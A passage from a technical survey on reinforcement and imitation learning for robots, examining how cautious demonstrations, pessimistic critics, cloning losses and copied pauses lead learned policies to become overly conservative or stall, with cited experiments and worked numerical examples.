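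The demonstrators must differ only in caution, which is hard to arrange with people. A cautious driver may also be less skilled or visit fewer places. A controller with an adjustable safety margin would make a cleaner test. Training also has to run until both policies stop improving, because a gap that closes with more training means only that one policy learned more slowly.

An objective can also produce inaction without any demonstrator. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, a unicycle robot has to reach its target within 15 steps in at least 60 percent of runs, while driving as little as possible. The researchers solved this with dynamic programming, which divides the space into a grid and computes the best action for each cell by working backward from the last step. Under the usual objective, which averages driving over all runs, the robot used between 9 and 16 units of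 speed in successful runs but less than 1 in failed ones. It was allowed to fail in 40 percent of runs, and it could drive least in those by staying near the start. Bolder demonstrations would not change this, because staying there is optimal under this objective. The researchers instead changed the objective to count driving only in successful runs.

### How caution reaches the policy

Suppose a cart can pass close to a shelf or make a wide turn that takes four seconds longer. Both routes respect the cost limit, but the demonstrator always turned wide. This habit can reach the learned policy in four ways:

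- A cloning loss or a regularizer penalizes every departure from the wide turn, even after the critic has learned that the close route is quicker. This is how the delivery robot trained on conservative data ended up too slow.
- The data contain no close passes, so a cloned policy may never try one.
- The critic is pessimistic about unfamiliar actions. Say it correctly estimates the close route at 0.90 and the wide one at 0.80, but with uncertainties of 0.20 and 0.02. If the learner subtracts the uncertainty from each estimate, the wide route wins by 0.78 to 0.70.
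- Training starts from a policy that turns wide, and every small change to that policy makes it worse.

A designer can test for each of these separately by turning off the imitation loss, adding a few recordings of close passes, removing the critic's uncertainty penalty, or starting from a different policy with the same data. Fixing only one may change nothing. For example, if the designer turns off the imitation loss but keeps the uncertainty penalty, the cart will still turn wide and never collect the data that would reduce the critic's uncertainty.

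### Adding expert trajectories to random data

The most direct evidence comes from Li and Zitnik, who replaced part of RADT's random training data with expert trajectories from the earlier RbSL study, where the obstacles were solid. They repeated the test with the robot arm and the box, using 0, 10, 20 and 30 percent expert data for both RADT and AM-Lag. As before, they retrained AM-Lag, but not RADT, for each box width.

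| Box width | RADT success, 0% → 30% expert | AM-Lag success, 0% → 30% expert | AM-Lag time in box, 0% → 30% expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 98.9% → 95.0% | 95.0% → 94.1% | 1.1% → 2.1% |
| 0.20 | 98.3% → 88.8% | 95.5% → 93.5% | 25.5% → 14.6% |
| 0.24 | 100% → 79.4% | 96.4% → 83.3% | 45.7% → 32.3% |

RADT also avoided the larger boxes better with expert data. When it was trained on random data alone, its arm spent 40.9 percent of the time in the box at a width of 0.24. Li and Zitnik report that, with expert data, RADT still spent less time in the larger boxes than AM-Lag, so its figure with 30 percent expert data was below 32.3 percent. They suggest that the experts made wide arcs around the box and that RADT learned to do the same.

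The time limit may explain much of the drop in success. Every episode ended after 50 steps, and a larger box requires a longer detour, so an arm that goes around it properly may arrive too late. Li and Zitnik raise this possibility. Unfamiliar box sizes can't be the whole explanation, because AM-Lag trained on each size and its success also fell. But unfamiliarity may have made the drop larger for RADT, which lost 21 percentage points at the largest width, compared with 13 for AM-Lag.

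The experiment also differs from the proper test in two ways. It varied the amount of expert data instead of the expert's caution, so the learner saw both more skilled movement and less random movement. It also set no cost limit to define how much avoidance was enough. An arm that spends a third of its time in a forbidden box is hardly too cautious, so the results for large boxes show a trade-off between avoidance and success, but not that the caution was excessive.

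The results for the smallest box are a better hint of inherited caution. With expert data, RADT's success rate fell by about 4 points, while avoidance changed little. Inherited caution would produce this pattern, but a difference this small, over three training runs, could be chance. Rerunning the test with a longer time limit, and with experts who pass the box at different distances, would help determine whether the policy inherited the experts' caution.

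Li and Zitnik found a similar trade-off unrelated to demonstrations. The regions to avoid in their mazes were circles, but the researchers described each one to RADT as the square around it, which has 27 percent more area. When they described the circles exactly, success rose by 3 to 6 points, while the time spent in the regions increased only slightly. Some of RADT's caution in the mazes therefore probably came from descriptions that made the regions larger than they were.

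### Starting from the safest policy

*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* solved the unicycle task with dynamic programming and reinforcement learning, using the revised objective for both. Because the sparse reward made learning difficult, reinforcement learning started from a cautious policy, trained with a very large reward for reaching the target safely so that it was as safe as possible. The paper then lowered this reward until the robot succeeded about 60 percent of the time, a change that was expected to make the robot take more risks in return for shorter routes.

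These are the average amounts of speed the robot used in successful runs:

| Environment | Dynamic programming | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.23 | 15.30 |
| Simple with a slit | 14.31 | 16.30 |
| Zigzag | 12.63 | 14.45 |
| Balls | 7.04 | 9.31 |

In the second environment, a narrow slit through the unsafe area offers a risky shortcut. The reinforcement learner never used the slit, and its cost was almost the same as that of dynamic programming in the environment without one. The paper concludes that the learner reached a local optimum, and suggests that it may have taken conservative routes because it started from the safest policy.

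The layout makes the explanation plausible. If the robot changed the long route a little at a time, it would have to try routes that run into the unsafe area before it reached the slit. Each of those routes is worse than the long one, even when the route through the slit is better.

However, the researchers didn't train the same learner from a bolder starting policy, so other weaknesses of the learner could explain the gap. Dynamic programming is also an imperfect benchmark, because it used a grid and only 50 possible actions, and reinforcement learning beat it in the simple environment. A bolder start might also have failed, since the large reward was there to make the sparse task learnable. The policy had no human demonstrator, so the result isn't evidence about imitation.

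### Learners that surpassed slow demonstrators

Many learners improve on their demonstrators. SAVED and DDPGfD, for example, both learned to finish in far fewer steps than the demonstrations took.

In both cases, the reward favored finishing sooner, so moving slowly lowered the return. Both learners could also try faster movements and observe the results. Neither used a cloning loss that would have kept pulling it back to the demonstrator's speed. Nair and colleagues did use one, but their Q-filter could switch it off.

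These successes don't show that learners also become less cautious than their demonstrators. A slow demonstration of the right path contains nearly everything the learner needs to do the task faster, but a demonstrator who avoids a region provides no data about what happens there. SAVED's surgical robot, for example, learned to tie its knot faster but had to stay close to the demonstrated path.

Safety penalties also make it harder for the learner to discover that it can be less cautious than the demonstrator. It may benefit immediately from moving faster, but its first unskilled attempts to pass closer to an obstacle may end in collisions. The critic may then assign a low value to passing close, which favors keeping the demonstrator's distance.

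### Fading out a safe guide

One way to loosen the tie to a cautious policy is to follow it only while the learner is unsafe. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, first train a guide in a controlled environment, where accidents do no harm. The guide learns to move around within the cost limit without knowing the eventual task. A second policy, the student, then learns the real task with the reward

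r + λ log π_guide(a | s)

plus a bonus for varied actions. The second term rewards the student for choosing actions the guide would probably choose. Its weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier, so the student imitates the guide more when its costs exceed the limit and less when they don't.

Suppose the guide stops in front of a narrow passage 95 percent of the time and advances the other 5 percent. The imitation term then favors stopping by λ(ln 0.95 − ln 0.05), or about 2.94λ. If advancing earns 1 more unit of reward, and we ignore costs and the bonus for variety, the student will advance once λ falls below about 0.34. A student that has learned to stay safe can therefore start advancing without waiting for a fixed schedule to lower λ.

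The pull toward the guide can fade only if the cost limit is positive, because with a limit of zero the multiplier never falls, however safe the student becomes.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The student learned the task faster with the adaptive weight than with a fixed or steadily decreasing one. The choice of weight did not affect safety, so the slower versions gained nothing from following the guide longer.

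They also compared two guides, which comes close to a proper test of whether a student inherits its guide's caution. One guide was trained only to act as randomly as possible within the cost limit, and it explored little of the space. The other was also rewarded for moving farther at each step, and it covered much more ground. Both guides were safe, and so were both students during training, but the student with the wide-ranging guide needed less training to find a good policy. A guide that explores little evidently delays learning. The comparison doesn't show that such a guide limits the final policy, and neither guide was demonstrating the task.

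Who controls the robot during training also matters. In the best version, the student acts until the first unsafe step of an episode, and then the guide takes over until the end. Yang and colleagues compared this with several alternatives:

- If only the guide acted, training was safe, but the student never learned a policy that was both safe and optimal. The guide's trajectories presumably didn't show it enough of what its own choices would lead to.
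- If only the student acted, it eventually learned a safe policy but violated the cost limit early on.
- If the guide's share of control shrank on a fixed schedule, the robot exceeded the cost limit in the two harder environments.

Yang and colleagues pretrained two standard safe learners to explore within the cost limit, and then gave them the real task. Starting from a safe policy did not make them safer during training, and sometimes it made things worse.

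Caution may have persisted in the unicycle task, but here it disappeared. The reward could explain the difference. These robots were rewarded at every step for getting closer to the goal, so training could begin to favor less cautious behavior immediately. The unicycle had no such signal, and its better route was separated from the one it already followed. If this explanation is right, a cautious starting policy is most likely to have a lasting effect when rewards are sparse, which is also when designers most want to use one.

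### Keeping unseen actions available

Fading out the guide's influence helps only if the policy still has some chance of acting differently from the guide. Behavior cloning can remove that chance. With a finite set of actions, it gives action a in state s the probability n(s, a)/n(s), where n(s) is the number of times the demonstrator was in state s and n(s, a) is the number of times they took action a there. An action the demonstrator rarely takes may be missing from a small dataset, in which case its probability is zero.

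*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves that a cloned policy's omission of an action can block later improvement. In the paper's worst case, two environments differ only in the effect of the omitted action. Practice with this policy cannot reveal which environment it is in, so in at least one of them the expected return stays at least half a unit below the best possible.

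Their remedy accounts for uncertainty about what the demonstrator would do. If there are A possible actions and all behaviors are equally plausible at the outset, the probability of each action becomes

(n(s, a) + 1) / (n(s) + A)

Suppose a demonstrator reached a doorway four times and waited each time. If the only possible actions are waiting and going through, cloning gives going through a probability of 0, while the new formula gives it 1/6. Mixing a small share of the formula's policy into the cloned one preserves the original performance guarantee, up to a constant factor, and ensures that the result has some chance of trying every action the demonstrator would take. Adding the same amount of random noise everywhere is less efficient because it also disrupts behavior in states where the right action is clear.

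For robots with continuous movements, Wagenmaker and colleagues train several networks on different random samples of the demonstrations. The networks disagree where the demonstrator's behavior is uncertain, so the method adds more noise to the recorded actions there before training the policy on them.

They then improved each policy by letting it practice, training a critic on the results, and having the critic choose among several actions proposed by the policy. These are the average success rates on 16 simulated kitchen tasks:

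| Policy | Before practice | After 2,000 practice attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 22.2% | 36.3% |
| Cloning with uniform noise | 20.9% | 47.6% |
| Posterior cloning | 23.5% | 63.4% |

On a physical robot with ten demonstrations of putting corn in a pot, 100 practice attempts raised ordinary cloning from 3 to 5 successes in 20 trials and posterior cloning from 7 to 13.

Another experiment suggests why the method works. On a simulated lifting task, the researchers used one policy to collect practice data and another to propose actions afterward. With ordinary cloning for both policies, the success rate was 68 percent. Using posterior cloning only to propose actions raised this to 83 percent, but using it only to collect data lowered it to 29 percent. The critic could learn from the cloned policy's attempts which actions were good, but the cloned policy proposed too few good actions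 for the critic to choose from.

This helps with actions that are missing by accident, but much less with consistent caution. If the demonstrator waits at the doorway on all of 100 visits, the formula gives a probability of 1/102 for going through. That estimate correctly reflects that this person almost always waits, but the method cannot determine whether waiting was necessary. A reliably timid demonstrator will therefore still produce a mostly timid policy.

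The extra variety could also be dangerous. The method adds the most noise where demonstrations are scarce, and demonstrators may have avoided those places because they were harmful. None of these experiments had safety costs, so they did not measure this danger. A designer using the method near real hazards would need a separate safeguard, such as a recovery policy, to check the proposed actions.

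### Policies that can learn from a first attempt

Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue more broadly that offline methods should be less cautious when the policy will keep learning after training on recorded data. Most offline methods treat every action outside the data as suspect because the learner won't get a chance to correct a mistake. But if the policy gives an action almost no probability, that action may be hard to recover later, even if a single attempt would show that it is better.

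They propose training an "adaptive policy prior", a policy that remembers what has happened since it was deployed, sometimes tries uncertain actions, and changes its behavior if they fail. Memory can make it worthwhile to try something that would otherwise be a mistake. Suppose a delivery robot's usual route takes 20 minutes. The data don't show whether a shortcut is open, but there is a 10 percent chance that it is. If so, the trip takes 5 minutes, and if not, the robot loses 3 minutes turning back.

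A robot without memory has to treat every delivery the same way. It should never try the shortcut, because always trying it takes 21.2 minutes per delivery on average, compared with 20 on the usual route. A robot with memory can try the shortcut once and use what it learned on later deliveries. Over ten deliveries, this takes 187.7 minutes on average, compared with 200 on the usual route. The robot without memory is right to be cautious, but only because it can't learn from earlier deliveries.

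The example assumes that a failed attempt does little harm. If the shortcut might destroy the robot, it may not survive to use what it learned. Ni and colleagues respond to the general worry about safety by arguing that an adaptive policy can still avoid risk while using new evidence to revise its decisions. That seems right for hazards the robot can detect before it's too late, such as a closed gate at the start of the shortcut. For other hazards, someone has to supply the evidence another way. The paper offers only an argument for adaptive priors, so it doesn't settle how much exploration a given cost limit would allow.

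### When practice erases the demonstrated skill

Loosening the tie too quickly creates the opposite problem. In offline-to-online training, a learner first trains on recorded data and then improves through its own practice. *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Lee and Park, 2026) cites earlier work in which practicing on new data alone made learners forget what they had learned and perform much worse. Similarly, an untrained critic ruined the cloned block-stacking policy in the first round of training.

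With safety penalties, forgetting can lead to inaction. The agent in the opening section imitated a mediocre driver, and each of its attempts was worth 0.2. If a few bad updates reduce its success rate from 30 to 5 percent and raise the penalty from 0.1 to 0.15, an attempt is worth −0.10, and standing still becomes better. The designer then sees a motionless robot and may blame a timid demonstrator, although the demonstrator wasn't timid and training destroyed the skill.

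Testing the policy at regular intervals can distinguish these causes. If the policy is too cautious right after imitation, the likely cause is the data or the imitation method. If it completes the task at first but stops moving during practice, forgetting or the penalties are more likely causes than the demonstrator's caution.

Keeping the recorded data in training protects the skill, but poor recordings can also hold the learner back. Song and colleagues therefore adjust how often the learner samples each trajectory according to how closely it matches the current policy. For a trajectory of T steps, the sampling weight is

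exp( (1/κT) · Σ log π(a_t | s_t) )

where κ controls how strongly the match counts. As the policy improves, it stops resembling the poor recordings, and the learner samples them less.

They tested this with three learning algorithms. The table gives normalized scores, averaged over the algorithms, after a million steps of practice:

| Recorded data | Uniform sampling | Half recorded, half new | Adaptive sampling |
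|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 18.8 | 22.6 | 32.0 |
| Replay buffer of a partly trained agent | 75.4 | 75.1 | 86.6 |
| Partly trained agent | 70.3 | 82.3 | 86.7 |
| Partly trained agent and expert | 97.5 | 97.7 | 100.3 |
| Maze tasks | 78.6 | 84.8 | 88.2 |

The advantage over an even split was largest for the two poorest kinds of data, where the learner had the most to discard. But sampling can become too selective. When Song and colleagues raised the cap on how much a single action's probability could count, the learner in one maze kept drawing on a small part of its data, so its score fell from 82 to about 30.

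These tasks had no safety penalties, and this method could leave a penalized learner worse off. Suppose the current policy waits 90 percent of the time and moves 10 percent of the time, whatever the state. A recording of someone waiting matches that policy much better than a recording of someone moving. With κ = 0.5, the value used for two of the three algorithms, the learner would sample each step of the waiting recording 81 times as often as each step of the moving one. With κ = 5, used for the third, the ratio would be only about 1.5.

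An inactive policy would thus lead adaptive sampling to choose fewer of the demonstrations that could get the policy moving again. Reserving a fixed share of every batch for successful demonstrations would prevent this, and adaptive sampling could still choose the rest. Nair and colleagues reserved one transition in nine for demonstrations.

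## Pauses and false cues copied from demonstrations

A robot can learn to stand still even from a demonstrator who is no more cautious than the task requires, which distinguishes this problem from inherited conservatism. Drivers wait at red lights because they have to, and people who steer a robot arm remotely often pause before a delicate grasp to judge the distance. The recordings don't include the reasons for these pauses, so a cloned policy may link them to the wrong cue and never start moving again.

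### Causal confusion

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a cloned policy that fails because it misidentifies the causes of the expert's actions. In their example, the camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, since a driver who is braking in one frame is usually still braking in the next. The policy therefore learns to brake when the light is on. When it drives, the light stays off until the policy itself brakes, so it may not brake for a pedestrian. A policy trained with the dashboard masked has less information but drives better.

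Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the error, because the false cue works there too. De Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the inputs of policies for two control tasks and three Atari games. These policies either needed many more demonstrations to match policies without the extra input or never matched them. In Pong, the policy with the extra input was better at predicting the expert's moves in held-out recordings but worse at playing.

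Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, cloned an expert drone-piloting program from about 5.5 million frames. On held-out frames, the policy's median velocity error was 0.02 meters per second, but it failed all 60 simulated missions. The policy was mostly repeating its last velocity command, which was one of its inputs. Replacing that input with the last command from another frame changed the output by 0.85 meters per second, while replacing the image or the goal changed it by only 0.01. When Lee removed the last command from the inputs, the policy relied on the measured velocity instead.

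### Why a stopped car stays stopped

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) identified the inertia problem, a form of causal confusion that directly produces inaction. In driving data, a car that is standing still in one frame is nearly always standing still in the next. The cloned policy learns to associate low speed with not accelerating, so it stops too often and has trouble restarting.

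Invented numbers show how strong this cue is. Suppose a driver waits at 100 red lights for about 20 seconds each, at ten frames per second, and accelerates in the first green frame:

| Light | Frames in which the driver waits | Frames in which the driver accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 19,900 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 100 |

The rule "if stopped, stay stopped" is correct in 99.5 percent of these frames, but a car that follows it never moves again after stopping at its first traffic light.

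A policy that can detect the traffic light may still get stuck. Suppose its network recognizes 95 percent of green lights but mistakes red for green in 2 percent of frames. It then classifies the light as green in 95 frames where the driver accelerated and in 398 where the driver waited, so the driver waited in 81 percent of the frames classified as green. If the policy picks the most likely action, it waits at the green light and keeps waiting in every later frame. The recordings contain no example of a car standing at a light that has been green for ten seconds, because the driver always left at once.

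### More driving data, more standing still

Codevilla and colleagues used NoCrash, a benchmark in the driving simulator CARLA, to measure the problem. The car must reach a goal within a time limit without a significant collision, in empty streets, regular traffic or dense traffic. The demonstrator was a program with access to the exact positions of all cars and pedestrians. It kept a steady speed and stopped only when there was a reason to.

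A failure counted as inertia if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data. On empty streets in a new town with new weather, a policy trained on 10 hours of driving succeeded in 91 percent of episodes and timed out in 4 percent. A policy trained on 100 hours succeeded in 55 percent and timed out in 42 percent. It also ran 78 percent of red lights, compared with 64 percent for the first policy, so stopping at red lights more often can't explain the extra waiting.

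More data hurt in some conditions but helped in the new town with familiar weather, where timeouts on empty streets fell from 13 to 8 percent. Training was also unstable. Of two policies that differed only in their random seed, one crashed more and the other stopped when there was no danger. All 100 hours came from a single town, so the extra recordings added many more waiting frames but little variety in what the car saw while waiting.

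Their remedy was to have the network also predict the car's current speed from the camera image. The speed prediction and the driving commands share the same visual features, so training pushes those features to represent things that go with speed, such as free road ahead or the state of a traffic light. The policy then depends less on the speedometer. These are the NoCrash success rates without and with speed prediction:

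| Test conditions | Empty streets | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 92% → 97% | 72% → 83% | 28% → 42% |
| New weather | 98% → 96% | 69% → 77% | 27% → 47% |
| New town | 60% → 66% | 42% → 49% | 12% → 23% |
| New town and weather | 66% → 90% | 54% → 56% | 13% → 24% |

The largest gain in success rate from speed prediction was 24 percentage points, on empty streets in a new town with new weather. Success also depends on avoiding collisions, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from reducing inertia. Codevilla and colleagues still saw cars get stuck with speed prediction, and the policies that timed out more often with 100 hours of data already used it.

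### Robot hands that stall before contact

Robot arms stall in a similar way. In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) define idling as a period longer than T steps in which the robot's joint positions change by less than a threshold ε from one step to the next. They studied nine simulated two-armed tasks, such as putting a glass on a rack, with 214 to 616 human demonstrations each. The demonstrators often paused before difficult movements, and the trained policies stalled in the same places. Idling occurred in 84.9 percent of the failed episodes.

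The variance of the policy's actions was about six times lower in idle states than elsewhere, which suggests that it stalls because it keeps choosing the same useless action rather than because it keeps switching between two plans.

Chen and colleagues use the stall as a signal. When their program detects idling, it replaces the policy's command with

a = σ·s_now + (1 − σ)·s_start

where s_now and s_start are the current and initial joint positions. With σ = 0.6, the command is 40 percent of the way back to the starting pose. The policy then resumes from a slightly different position, where it may choose a different action.

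This raised the average success rate on the simulated tasks by 4.4 percentage points without further training. The gain was almost 10 points for putting fruit in a bowl, but smaller for insertion tasks, where objects often ended up in positions far from any in the demonstrations. Random noise helped less. When a physical three-fingered hand had to plug in a connector, lifting the arm 5 centimeters after a stall raised the success rate by 15 to 35 points, depending on the connector, with 20 trials per method.

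The physical hand idled in 90 percent of its failures even though its training data contained no pauses. The data came from a reinforcement learner in simulation, and Chen and colleagues attribute the stalls to differences between simulation and reality and to details the cameras couldn't resolve. A stall before contact therefore doesn't prove that the policy copied a human pause.

### Deleting the motionless frames

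If pauses in the data cause stalls, the obvious remedy is to delete them. *MoMaGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this for a household robot. Its operators work in simulation, where depth is hard to judge, and they often hold the gripper almost still before a grasp. The program discards any five-step stretch in which no joint position changes by 0.001 or more.

Li and colleagues note that such pauses do the most harm to policies with little memory. One of their two policies takes two time steps as input, and the other takes only the current one. Suppose an operator hovers for 30 frames and then moves, while the camera image stays practically the same. The policy gets 30 examples of waiting and one of moving for the same input, and nothing in that input shows how long the robot has waited, so waiting is the best prediction in every frame.

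In *SCAP*, Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter threshold when preparing demonstrations of a robot arm that assembles wooden blocks. They delete a step if every joint moves by less than 0.0001 radians and the gripper's width changes by less than 0.1 millimeters. Each remaining frame's target is the next remaining position, so the policy learns to go straight from the state before the pause to the state after it.

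Lin and colleagues set no minimum length for a pause and no protected period around the gripper's opening or closing. The program checks that the number of gripper movements stays the same and that the deletions create no large jumps. They warn that these checks don't justify skipping waits for contact when the robot is in use. For example, a gripper may need a moment after it stops closing before its hold is firm, and joint positions alone may not show this.

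If we delete all the waiting frames in the traffic light example, the only remaining frames of a stopped car are the 100 in which the driver accelerates. The policy would then leave every stop immediately, whatever the color of the light.

Deleting only some frames creates a milder version of the same problem. Suppose we keep ten waiting frames per light. The network now classifies the light as green in 95 frames with acceleration and 20 without, so accelerating is correct in 83 percent of them. The car therefore starts on green, but also whenever the network mistakes red for green. If those mistakes are independent from frame to frame, the chance of at least one during a 20-second red light is 98 percent. Real mistakes tend to come in runs, which would lower the figure. Improving the network's recognition of the light is safer than deleting waiting frames, because those frames kept the policy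 from moving without strong evidence.

A pause is safe to delete if the robot could have moved on immediately with the same result. This is the case when the operator was only thinking, and also in *Practice Makes Policies* (2026), which removes frames in which a robot stood idle while a vision-language model computed the next step. Deleting a pause is unsafe when it gives something time to change, such as a light, a pedestrian, a swinging load or the pressure of a grip. Replaying the demonstration in a simulator without the pause would test whether it can be deleted, provided the simulator models whatever was changing.

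Removing small movements along with true pauses can reduce precision. Chen and colleagues trained a policy on demonstrations with small actions removed and had it carry out 40 steps at a time instead of 20 before using new camera images. A longer sequence is more likely to contain the movement that ends the pause. Idling fell from 84.9 to 3.5 percent of failures, but overall performance often got worse, even with careful tuning, so many episodes that no longer idled must have failed for another reason. Chen and colleagues suspect the deleted actions included ones needed for precise work. The longer sequences may also have contributed, since the robot reacts to new images only half as often.

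Other methods shorten slow passages selectively. *VOLT* (2026) uses vision and language models to find the parts of a demonstration that a robot can safely speed up, such as reaching for a cup, and leaves the speed unchanged in parts that need precision. Its policies ran up to 2.57 times as fast as policies trained on the raw demonstrations, with similar success rates.

### Shortcuts that solve the imitation problem exactly

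More varied data should weaken a false cue, because the cue will sometimes be wrong. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, argue that one kind of shortcut is different. They keep a large pretrained robot model fixed and train a small network, the residual head, to correct it. When an operator takes over, the head learns the difference between the operator's action a_h and the base model's action a_b:

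Δ* = a_h − a_b

The robot then carries out a_b + Δ. Suppose the head receives a_b as an input, along with the camera images and the robot's state x. It can then fit the label with

Δ = f(x) − a_b

where f(x) predicts the operator's whole action. The two copies of a_b cancel, and the robot carries out f(x). Guo and colleagues prove that training the head is therefore equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch. The shortcut is an exact solution to the imitation problem, so they conclude that no amount of data removes it. Their remedy is to withhold a_b from the head and give it only the size of the base model's intended step.

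They tested this in a simulation of placing a soft pad on a target. The base model succeeded in 57.5 percent of trials, the corrected model in 95 percent, and a version whose head also received a_b in 40 percent. In many of that last version's failures, the gripper hovered over the target, making small back-and-forth movements until time ran out. There were few trials, but a drop from 95 to 40 percent is unlikely to be due to chance.

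The proof explains less than this result suggests. It assumes that the head can represent any function of its inputs, but the actual head is a small network whose training penalizes large corrections. Even an exact solution, in which the head cancels the base model, would do no harm if f(x) predicted the operator's action perfectly. Guo and colleagues attribute the damage to a small head having to learn the whole task from a few takeovers. More data wouldn't remove the equivalence, but it could improve f(x).

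The proof also doesn't distinguish the remedy from the faulty design. Guo and colleagues define a_b as a function of the images, the robot's state and the instruction. With a fixed instruction, a head that receives the images and the state could in principle compute a_b and cancel it, so the same equivalence holds without a_b as an input. The practical difference must be that reproducing the output of a very large model is much harder than copying an input. That is a plausible reason for the remedy to work, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

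In the inertia problem, the rule "if stopped, stay stopped" is not an exact solution in this sense. It is wrong in 100 of the invented frames, so a policy that reads the light perfectly would do better. The operator who hovers for 30 frames is closer to Guo and colleagues' case. If only the operator knows the reason for moving, waiting is the best prediction for a policy without memory, and a thousand more recordings would leave the ratio at 30 to 1. The policy needs different information, such as how long it has waited, or different labels.

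Guo and colleagues also change the labels, taking the path from the operator but the length of each step from the base model. A pause adds no length to the path, so the label is a point beyond the pause. Without this change, success on the pad task fell from 95 to 77.5 percent. The method assumes that the operator's pace is unrelated to the task, which would be wrong for a pause that lets a grip settle.

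### When reward corrects a pause and when penalties keep it

With reinforcement learning, the robot can find out what happens if it moves, which the recordings don't show. De Haan and colleagues use this to identify false cues. They train one policy that works with any subset of its inputs, run it with different subsets, and fit a linear model of how each input affects the total reward. The policy then keeps the inputs that help. For example, a car that ignored its speedometer and so drove away from the light would earn more reward than one that stayed. On the two control tasks, this method nearly closed the gap within tens of episodes. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes a driving system, RAD, that also uses reinforcement learning, with specialized rewards, to counter causal confusion.

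Reward can also correct a policy that is merely slow. *SpeedAug* (2025) fine-tunes cloned policies with reinforcement learning to make them faster, and *SpeedTuning* (2026) trains a second policy that sets how fast the cloned one runs. Changing the speed helps less if the cloned policy has stalled completely, since a command to stay put has the same effect at any speed.

All of this assumes that moving is worth more than standing still. If a strong penalty and a rare reward make the robot's early attempts worth less than waiting, training reinforces a copied pause instead of removing it.

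A cloning loss can strengthen the effect, even with a Q-filter, because the demonstrated action during a pause is to wait. If penalties have led the critic to rate waiting above moving, the filter keeps the cloning loss on whenever the policy moves, so the critic and the cloning loss both push the policy toward waiting. Pauses also tend to occur before delicate contact, where early attempts are most likely to fail and incur penalties.

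None of these experiments trains a policy with copied pauses under a strong penalty and a rare reward. Guo and colleagues come closest to the rare-reward condition. They trained HIL-SERL, a method that combines demonstrations, human takeovers and reinforcement learning, with a sparse reward for plugging in a connector. After two hours of human data, it succeeded in 3.3 percent of trials, compared with 53.3 percent for their own method. They describe HIL-SERL's result as a failure to converge. This shows how hard the sparse reward was, but because they report no safety penalty, it doesn't show whether penalties preserve pauses.

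Lee's drone is the closest safety-related example. After further training in which an expert program labeled the states the drone reached, it completed 21.1 percent of missions. A safety filter that overrode dangerous commands raised this to 52.2 percent and cut crashes from 72.2 to 22.2 percent, but timeouts rose from 2.8 to 23.3 percent. The filter acted during flight and didn't change what the policy had learned.

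A direct test would train four policies, two on demonstrations with pauses and two on the same demonstrations with the unnecessary pauses removed. One policy from each pair would then practice with a sparse reward alone, and the other with the same reward and a strong penalty. If the penalty preserves copied pauses, only the policy that had both the pauses and the penalty should keep stalling where the demonstrators hesitated. If both penalized policies stall there, the penalty is enough to cause the inaction without any pause to copy.
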